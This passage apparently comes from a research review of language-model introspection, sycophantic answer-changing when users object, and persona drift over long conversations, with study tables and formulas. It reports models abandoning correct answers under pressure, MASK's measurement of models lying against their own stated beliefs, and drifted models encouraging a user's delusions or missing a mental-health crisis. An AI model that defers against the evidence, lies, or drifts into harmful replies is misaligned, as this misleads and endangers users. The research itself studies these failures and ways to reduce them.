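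The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. After a "no" answer, the chance of an injection would then fall to 28%, but about one in ten "yes" answers would be false. A small trained addition to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training set without adding false alarms. A model may therefore fail to report a state because of how its developers trained it to answer, even when information about the state is present.

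### States that arise naturally

A model that detects disturbances may still be unable to read its normal activations. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the two abilities directly in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to report a single internal number, such as how active a certain neuron was at the word "hello", then tested each model on natural values and on values they had replaced while the model was running.

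After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B reported neurons' natural values well. But when researchers replaced those values, its reports often failed to follow the change, especially for neurons in later layers. The model had learned to predict a neuron's value from related information without reading the neuron, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. If a model succeeded only on replaced values, that would suggest it detects anomalies but can't read normal states. Concept-injection experiments can't rule this out because they test only altered states.

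Tang and colleagues largely solved the problem by including replaced values in the training. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}}$ as the errors on the two kinds of value, the model minimises

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,D$$

where $D$ measures how far its ordinary predictions have drifted from the original model's, and $w$ and $\beta$ are weights. Reports on replaced values improved greatly, and reports on natural values became more accurate in unfamiliar text. The skill carried over to other token positions but not to neurons or layers outside the training. Training on stated confidence, as in RLCR, has no comparable safeguard. It can produce a well-calibrated number without making the model read its own uncertainty.

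*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control an internal state. Four Llama and Qwen models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on how positive its activations were, as measured by a probe, and had to try to raise the score without knowing what it measured. Since the text never changed, a model could succeed only by changing its activations. The probe's readings rose over time, but they rose about as much when the scores were random. Control was statistically significant in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

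By contrast, Lindsey found that when Claude wrote a sentence unrelated to aquariums, its activations represented aquariums more strongly if he had told it to think about them than if he had told it not to. His prompt named the target, so the model didn't have to discover which internal state to change. Aoki and colleagues' test also requires learning from feedback, which a model could fail to do even if it had some access to its activations.

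### Knowledge of the model's own correctness

The probes described earlier can predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. This might reflect privileged access, or just the difficulty of the question, which any capable model could judge. To separate these explanations, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on a model's own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question in *Masked by Consensus*. All the probes predicted whether the first model would answer correctly.

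On complete sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Llama's activations can predict Qwen's success quite well by predicting Llama's own. To remove the effect of this overlap, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations, averaged over layers.

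| Model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, models disagree | HotpotQA, models disagree | Mathematics, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The advantages in the two middle columns are all statistically significant. They emerge between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network and grow in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that each model remembers different facts, so its own activations show whether it has retrieved a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, so other models can judge it equally well.

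The advantage is small, however. The "roughly 5%" that Ashuach and colleagues report is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not five points of AUROC. Their published figures imply that on the trivia and HotpotQA questions where models disagreed, the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.49 to 0.57, close to chance. Using only these questions also puts the other models' probes at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction for the first. The advantage is therefore evidence that activations contain model-specific information about correctness, but it doesn't measure how much an operator would gain in ordinary use.

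The study also doesn't show that a model can use this information in a self-report, because the researchers extracted it with probes trained outside the model. The models Miao and Ungar tested, for example, made little use of such information when stating their confidence.

### Reports about what influenced an answer

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, checked models' explanations of their answers at the level of single words. They had two Qwen 3.5 models and two Gemma 3 models write a chain of thought, then deleted one earlier word at a time and recomputed the next-word probabilities. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most likely next word.

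When deleting a word changed the model's most likely next word, the researchers showed the same model the passage with that word marked and asked whether deleting it would change the next word. Depending on the question set, the Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of these words, and the Gemma models for 11% to 46%. Larger models were not consistently better. The researchers also measured how much each word of the prompt affected the whole response. The models denied the influence of 9% to 68% of the words with a substantial effect. But the prompt for this second test described common function words as almost always filler, which encouraged denials.

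These denial rates don't measure how well the models distinguish influential words from others. A model that always answered "yes" would have a denial rate of zero, because the rates don't count cases where a model claimed that a word influenced it but deleting the word changed nothing. Some words also had only a slight influence. When two candidates are almost equally likely, as in the example, a tiny change can reverse their order, much as rounding did in the Feynman experiment. To predict the reversal, a model would have to work out what it would have written without the word, which is harder than observing a state it is already in.

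GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 and human annotators largely agreed with the models' judgments. In a sample of 150 words whose influence the models had denied, people rated 87% as superfluous to the reasoning. The models therefore seem to judge which words ought to matter, as any reader could, without access to which words actually influenced them.

Such judgements can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues found the most influential prompt word that the model judged irrelevant, blocked its direct influence and had the model answer again. On school mathematics problems, this raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 81.2%. Blocking the most influential word whether or not the model judged it relevant lowered accuracy to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number the model needed. The method doesn't depend on self-knowledge, since an outside model judged relevance as well as the original model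 or better.

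## Keeping or changing an answer when challenged

Users often tell a model that they doubt its answer. Researchers imitate this with a two-turn test, in which the model answers a question, receives an objection and answers again. The main concern is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, describe two early findings. Laban and colleagues (2023) asked ten models "Are you sure?" after classification tasks, and the models changed 46% of their answers on average. Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced sycophancy to training, finding that human raters, and the preference models trained on their ratings, favoured agreeable answers over correct ones.

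### Four outcomes

When challenged, a model may keep or abandon a right answer, and may keep or correct a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then abandons 16 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, ending with 74 right. A second model also starts with 80 right, but abandons 8 and corrects 18, ending with 90. Both models changed 26 answers, so the flip rate alone would not distinguish them.

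As with self-review, the effect of a challenge depends on the model's starting accuracy. The first model corrected half of its wrong answers and lost only a fifth of its right ones, but it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so its accuracy fell.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) counted losses and repairs on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They sent each objection separately after the same first answer.

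| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 lost, 7 repaired) | 166 (14 lost, 11 repaired) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 lost, 6 repaired) | 114 (30 lost, 11 repaired) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 lost, 10 repaired) | 49 (93 lost, 11 repaired) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6 lost, 12 repaired) | 77 (14 lost, 18 repaired) |

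GPT-5.2 did worst when the user merely expressed doubt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst when the user contradicted it. Llama 4 Scout became slightly more accurate after "You are wrong!" because it had started with more wrong answers than right ones. It corrected only 14% of its wrong answers and lost 19% of its right ones, so the improvement did not come from recognising its errors.

Saadat and Nemzer's overall score hides these differences because it gives 2 points if both answers are right, 1 if only one is right and 0 if neither is. This is equivalent to averaging the accuracy before and after the challenge, so a model gets the same point for changing a right answer to a wrong one as for correcting a wrong one. They also didn't have the model answer again without an objection, so some of the changes may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

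### Doubt and suggested answers

An objection can express doubt, suggest another answer, or do both. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two by sending different second messages after the same first answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. The model first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
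|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement | 8 | 2 |
| Objection only | 71 | 12 |
| Right answer only | 10 | 57 |
| Right answer with an objection | 15 | 65 |
| Wrong answer only | 77 | 1 |
| Wrong answer with an objection | 30 | 0 |

Tran concludes that the suggested answer changes the model's answer and the objection doesn't. That is true when the model corrects a wrong answer, but the objection alone made it abandon 60% of its right answers.

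The model also accepted suggestions made without an objection almost regardless of whether they were true. It adopted the right answer on 70% of the questions it had got wrong, and abandoned 65% of its right answers when the suggestion was wrong. It was much more selective when the suggestion came with an objection, with figures of 80% and 25%. Tran doesn't explain why the objection made a wrong suggestion less persuasive. Some models resisted wrong suggestions better. Phi-4 abandoned only 8 right answers when a wrong suggestion came with an objection, and corrected 50 wrong ones when the suggestion was right.

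When models were still wrong after being asked to answer again, they rarely corrected the error unless they were given the answer. Qwen2.5-7B still had 81 questions wrong at that point. It corrected two when asked again up to the fifth turn, and none when asked in a new conversation. When told the right answer, it corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. Tran also gave four models a sentence retrieved from a document. They corrected 67% to 76% of such errors when the sentence contained the answer and 2% to 12% when it didn't.

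Frontier models also respond differently to the two kinds of pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 of them on 240 short moral stories, asking whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Some of the user's follow-ups asserted the opposite verdict, and others disputed the answer without giving a verdict. To exclude ordinary variation, Huang and Zhang repeated each conversation without the follow-up and subtracted the share of answers that changed anyway:

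$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_{i,\text{pressure}} - r_{i,\text{control}}\bigr)$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of repeated answers on story $i$ that differ from the original verdict. The next table gives the effect in percentage points.

| Model | User fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
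| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models ranked similarly across different ways of asserting an opinion, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and across different ways of disputing the answer (0.88). But the correlation between the two kinds of pressure was −0.01, so a model's tendency to give in to a stated opinion barely predicts its tendency to give in when its answer is disputed. The stories have no answer key, so these results show that answers changed but not whether they became more or less accurate.

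### Arguments and their supposed authors

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep a right answer when given an argument for a wrong one. Models wrote arguments of 1 to 10 sentences for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In a new conversation, a model answered a question and, if it was right, received an argument for a wrong option and answered again. All seven models ran with reasoning switched off.

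Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, Gemma 4 26B 23.0%, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The length of the argument had little effect on average. The average flip rate varied more by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, where it is easier to argue for another option.

Telling a model that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session also raised the flip rate, by 7.1 percentage points on average. For example, the rate rose from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1. Without attribution, arguments written by other models were about as persuasive on average as the model's own. Differences between the models receiving the arguments explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, compared with 12% for differences between the models that wrote them.

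Nikeghbal and colleagues say that their design separates an argument's content from social pressure. However, the prompt introduces each argument as support for "another choice", and no condition names that choice without arguing for it. Since bare suggestions changed so many answers in Tran's experiment, part of the effect may come from naming the option. The small effect of length fits this explanation. The test also covers only answers that were right at first, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

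### Confounds in the tests

A suggested answer can distort comparisons meant to test something else. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. On its mathematics questions, it found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, and attributed the gap to timing. But an early objection has to name an alternative, since the model hasn't answered yet, while late objections at the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure don't name one.

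Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. They measured how often three small open models gave the answer the user had asserted, whether right or wrong. Naming an answer raised this rate considerably in all five comparisons. When both early and late objections named an answer, the early ones were less effective in three of the five comparisons, the opposite of SycEval's result. For Llama-3.1-8B on SycEval's questions, naming an answer raised the rate by 26.8 percentage points, and making the objection early then lowered it by 14.4. These results don't show how much of SycEval's published gap came from naming an answer, because SycEval tested different, proprietary models.

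Gupta and colleagues found that the instruction telling a model how to format its answer is another confound. When they moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, using the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The wording also changed slightly, so position may not be the only cause. Still, a benchmark with one fixed template could rank two models by how its formatting affects them.

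They also sampled 20 answers per question, because greedy decoding can hide sycophancy. If a model changes its answer when challenged 20% of the time, its most likely response is still to keep the answer, so greedy decoding would give a rate of 0%.

Huang and Zhang found a similar problem with yes/no questions. Under pressure, models tended to shift towards "no", both when asked whether an action was wrong and when asked whether it was acceptable. If a test uses only one phrasing, part of this shift will look like a change in the model's judgement of the action.

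The choice of questions also affects how sycophantic a model appears. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times beforehand to see how settled its verdict was. When a user confidently asserted the opposite, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control, averaged over all stories. On the ten stories where its initial judgements were most divided, the difference was 91.7 points, so a benchmark with more ambiguous questions would make the same model look more sycophantic. The difference was still 17.5 points on stories where all 21 judgements had agreed. In one of these stories, the narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it, and the user's opinion alone changed the verdict from acceptable to wrong.

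### Too sure of a first choice, too sensitive to criticism

Models can seem to keep their answers too firmly in one conversation and give them up too easily in another. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examined both tendencies, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then prompted it again, either showing or hiding its first choice, along with advice from another model whose accuracy was stated. The advice agreed with the first choice, opposed it or was missing. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its accuracy freely.

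The design allows a comparison with Bayes' rule, which gives the rational response to evidence. If the model has confidence $p$ in its choice, and an independent adviser who is right with probability $a$ recommends the other option, the new confidence should be

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the probability that the model is right falls to $0.24/(0.24+0.14) = 0.63$. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

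The researchers measured confidence using token probabilities rescaled to match accuracy. Without advice, Gemma's average confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right when that choice was hidden, but 21 percentage points above the Bayesian value when it was visible. The model had received no new information, so the increase came from seeing its own answer. This bias also made the model less likely to change its answer. Opposing advice changed 85% of answers when the first choice was hidden and 39% when it was visible.

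This resembles the bias in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, where six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers. The same bias may have made the argument in *Who Flips?* more persuasive when the prompt attributed it to the model, which would mean the bias can help overturn an answer as well as protect one.

Gemma also gave too much weight to opposing advice. When its first choice was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, and supporting advice 1.1 times as much. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet Gemma usually switched when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma's confidence was below 77%. When the adviser was 60% accurate, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 92%, while a Bayesian would switch only below 60%. For a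 70% accurate adviser, these thresholds were 96% and 70%.

The two biases partly cancel when the model is shown both its own answer and opposing advice. Its final confidence in that condition was only 9 points above the Bayesian value, so a test that used no other condition could miss both biases. Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and o1-preview tended to keep a visible answer, and that GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight. They could not check o1-preview for the second bias because its token probabilities weren't available. All these models are now old.

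### Calibration over several turns

A drop in confidence would warn the user when a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. To test for this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tried to persuade three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change their answers, and calculated expected calibration error separately for each turn of the conversation. With length-corrected token probability as the measure of confidence, Llama 3.1-8B's error on trivia rose from 0.06 at the first turn to 0.26 at the second, because the model was overconfident in its revised answers. Across three question sets, a right answer had become wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which this confidence rose.

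Other confidence signals behave differently in the same conversation. Tran measured four of them before and after a user objected to Qwen2.5-7B's answer and suggested a wrong one.

| Signal | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe trained on first answers | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
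| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

P(True) held up best, and fell sharply when the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. Stated confidence appears to improve, but this model was underconfident at both turns, with average confidence about 30 points below its accuracy. The probe's readings rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it adopted the right one, so they tracked which answer the model had settled on rather than whether that answer was correct. These patterns vary between models, and the probe result held on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

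Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later give or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. That experiment involved no objections from users.

High confidence is also easy to mistake for good calibration. Saadat and Nemzer asked their four models for a confidence from 1 to 100, added it to the score for right answers, subtracted it for wrong ones and took the average. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro, with a score of 69.0, was the best calibrated. But with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, a model that always stated 100 would get

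$$\frac{169 \times 100 - 31 \times 100}{200} = 69.0$$

Gemini's score therefore provides no evidence that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, MTCal, to estimate a model's confidence from its activations. For each answer, the network learns to predict the observed accuracy of answers from the same turn with similar confidence. On trivia, it lowered Llama's second-turn calibration error from 0.26 to 0.02. The Brier score over the whole conversation improved less, from 0.22 to 0.20, which is not far below the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. Like other probes, MTCal needs access to the model's activations and answers marked as right or wrong.

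### When a change of answer is rational

Even a bare objection can be evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and its users say "You are wrong!" to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.4$$

The model would then have good reason to check its work, but not necessarily to switch, because each alternative may be even less likely. Most flip tests challenge every answer, or only correct ones, so a challenge is not evidence of an error. A model that responds sensibly to real users could therefore lose points in such a test.

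Kumaran and colleagues removed this ambiguity by stating the adviser's reliability. Another way is to use questions with known answers and compare how often the same pressure makes a model give up right and wrong answers. Huang and Zhang did this with problems in which a model had to track two counters through many rounds of arithmetic. When the user asserted the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

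The written replies suggest why. Without pressure, Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical work in 15% of its replies. Four of the six follow-ups prompted new calculations, raising that share to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of those replies with visible work ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. In one reply it said it was recalculating, but it showed no work and gave a new, wrong value. Written work doesn't reveal everything a model computes, but together with the direction of the changes, it is good evidence that Sonnet 4.6 was correcting itself and Haiku 4.5 was deferring.

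Supporting reasoning in a model's earlier reply can make the model less likely to change its answer, even when the reasoning is wrong. When Huang and Zhang put a full, correct calculation into Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply, pressure made it abandon the right answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than in the control. When the reply contained just the final value and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. A calculation with one corrupted step also made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to give up the resulting wrong answer when the user disputed it, though it still corrected the faulty calculation far more often than it abandoned the sound one. The effect of a correct calculation did not clearly appear in a repeat with new problems.

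### Contradicting a stated belief

A model under pressure might also contradict its answer to a neutral question. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, tests for this. It first uses neutral questions to establish what the model treats as true. In a separate conversation, it gives the model a reason to state something else, such as an assignment to defend a company's reputation. MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answers, but doesn't count an evasive reply as one.

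MASK scores accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. A model that states a false belief it holds is therefore inaccurate but still honest, while denying a true belief makes it dishonest without lowering its accuracy score. Ren and colleagues found that larger models of that time were more accurate but not more honest.

The same comparison would not show whether a model in a flip test had been persuaded or was only being agreeable. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so in either case the model would tend to give its original answer in a new conversation. MASK largely avoids this problem because its pressure gives the model a motive to deny a fact but no evidence against it. But like other tests of belief, MASK relies on what the model says elsewhere to infer what it believes, so a model that was just as misleading in its neutral answers would appear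 honest.

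## Keeping the same character through a long conversation

A long conversation can change how a model presents itself as well as what it answers. For example, a chatbot told to be sarcastic may gradually become polite, or a coding assistant that usually says it has no preferences may start to praise Python. Researchers call this persona drift.

### The parts of a model's identity

A model can keep its name while its style changes, so researchers test the parts of its identity separately.

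| Part | Common test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name and developer | Ask the model who it is | Its instructions may contain the answer |
| Assigned role | Repeat a probe question as the conversation grows | How the model behaves when nobody asks about the role |
| Traits and style | Have people or another model score transcripts | Whether the model changed or only the topic |
| Stated values | Use a questionnaire, or dilemmas in which values conflict | What the model does when it has to act |
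| Claims about its own past | Look for invented memories in its replies | Whether the conversation called for fiction |

With open models, researchers can also measure how far the activations have moved from their usual position. This can show that a model has left its normal character, but not which character it has moved towards.

Models can be wrong even about their own names. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o through the developer interface which version of Claude it was, and it was often confused. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) set traps that asked AI agents to declare their model's name, and 15 models named a different model in 7,854 of 16,925 declarations (46%). This was a security test, so the percentage doesn't measure how models answer a user who asks who they are.

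A model's habits can be more distinctive. *Forty Questions* (2026) used requests such as "Name a color", and 40 one-word answers were enough to identify which of 94 models had answered 92.5% of the time.

### What personality questionnaires predict

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Post-training reduced the variability of the answers by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. But only about 24% of the links between a trait and behaviour in a task were statistically significant, and 52% of these went in the direction expected in people, compared with 50% by chance. The answers were therefore fairly stable but poorly predicted what the models would do.

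One reason may be that models recognise which trait a question measures and give the socially desirable answer, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) suggests. The paper found that the resulting profiles did not reliably describe how models respond to realistic user requests.

Newer tests compare the values a model states with the values it applies. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 40 questionnaire answers and 1,440 answers to value conflicts from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o's ratings of the questionnaire answers correlated with the models' own ratings at 0.87 on average. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire predicts behaviour.

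### Drift from an assigned role

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context), such as "Always reply in French", and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a program to score how well the reply followed the system prompt.

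In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually followed its own instruction less and adopted its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models are now old, but later work has found similar changes. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models had to keep up a sarcastic or cold style for 100 turns. The sarcastic replies became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, as each model moved back towards its own default.

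Li and colleagues suggested that drift happens because the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. When a model computes a new token, each attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the earlier tokens. The system prompt's share at step $t$ is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share instead stayed nearly level while the model was writing and dropped sharply between turns.

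Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the two declines occur together. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the system prompt while the model runs. It balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives, but this does not prove that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention might strengthen an instruction whatever the cause.

### The Assistant Axis

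A model can also drift when it has no assigned role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character of chat models in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. With five prompts per character and 240 questions, this gave 1,200 replies for each.
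2. Another language model checked whether each reply was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get vectors for each character.
4. They did the same for replies that the model gave as its ordinary self.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for ordinary replies and the average for fully played characters:

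$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto $v$, and lower values are further from the Assistant.

Any two sets of replies would give some such difference, so the researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors differ most, on the character vectors alone. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and analyst. The ordinary Assistant lay near the reviewer and analyst end, although its replies were not used to find the direction. In the middle layer, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis.

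Moving the activations along the axis changed how the models described themselves. The researchers told Qwen in a prompt that it was a debugger, then asked its name. It normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

### Which conversations cause drift

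To measure drift, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion about AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. All three tested models stayed close to the Assistant end in coding and writing but moved far from it in the therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't explain this drift.

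The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted its movement from the previous reply poorly ($R^2$ of 0.10). This suggests that the model responds mainly to what the user has just written, rather than being pushed a little further by each message. A steady slide may therefore partly reflect a conversation that is becoming more emotional or philosophical. This effect is hard to separate from the model's own drift, because each user message also depends on the model's earlier replies. Practical questions and requests for editing kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its experience moved them away.

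Some of the resulting replies were harmful. Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering AI consciousness, even after the user said their family members were worried. Llama told a distressed user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and later failed to recognise a mental health emergency.

### Limiting activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such replies by setting a minimum position on the axis, which they call activation capping:

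$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the minimum position along that axis. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activation's position is 3, the formula adds $2v$ to raise the position to 5. An activation at 7 is unchanged. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with $\tau$ near the average for ordinary Assistant replies. Performance on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall.

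When the researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays are illustrations more than independent tests, because the researchers had also used these case studies to check their choice of settings. The simulated users also couldn't react to the new replies.

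Capping did little against dispositions that came from fine-tuning. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on different descriptions of AI users and then applied the published cap. The cap did not change whether the models endorsed the descriptions they had learned. The antisocial version became less generous, with its average transfer falling from $4.01 to $3.29.

The axis may also depend on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared comparable vectors from different languages. Their average cosine similarity with the English vector was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little, so a limit calibrated in English may work less well in other languages.

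Position on the axis doesn't identify the character either. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant.

### Long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns, but coding agents can work for hours. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points they copied the context, told the model to set the coding aside and asked it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy, so the questions could not influence the session.

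Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, to exclude the effect of length alone. The drift gap is

$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after the real session}$$

Of 23 models from ten organisations given the same session of 1,242 user turns, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on the five questions about coding and the model itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to zero. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

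The change usually came early and did not build up, so "drift" is a misleading name for it. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Compaction, which condenses earlier parts of the session to save space, changed the gap by only −0.03 on average. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about the same effect as the real session, so the model seems to respond to coding text in general.

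The size of the effect is uncertain. Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but five judges from different model families disagreed even on whether the average gap was positive. Their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed that Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In the comparison of 23 models, most models continued a transcript that a Claude model had written, so their gaps may come from imitating Claude's style.

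Some changes on this scale aren't faults. A model that names Python as its favourite language gets a low score, but many users wouldn't mind, and the models still said they were AI assistants when the researchers asked. The clearest practical problem was with formatting. When told to output one command and nothing else, the four Anthropic models in the comparison broke the rule more often after the real session than after filler.

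### When an agent loses its assigned identity

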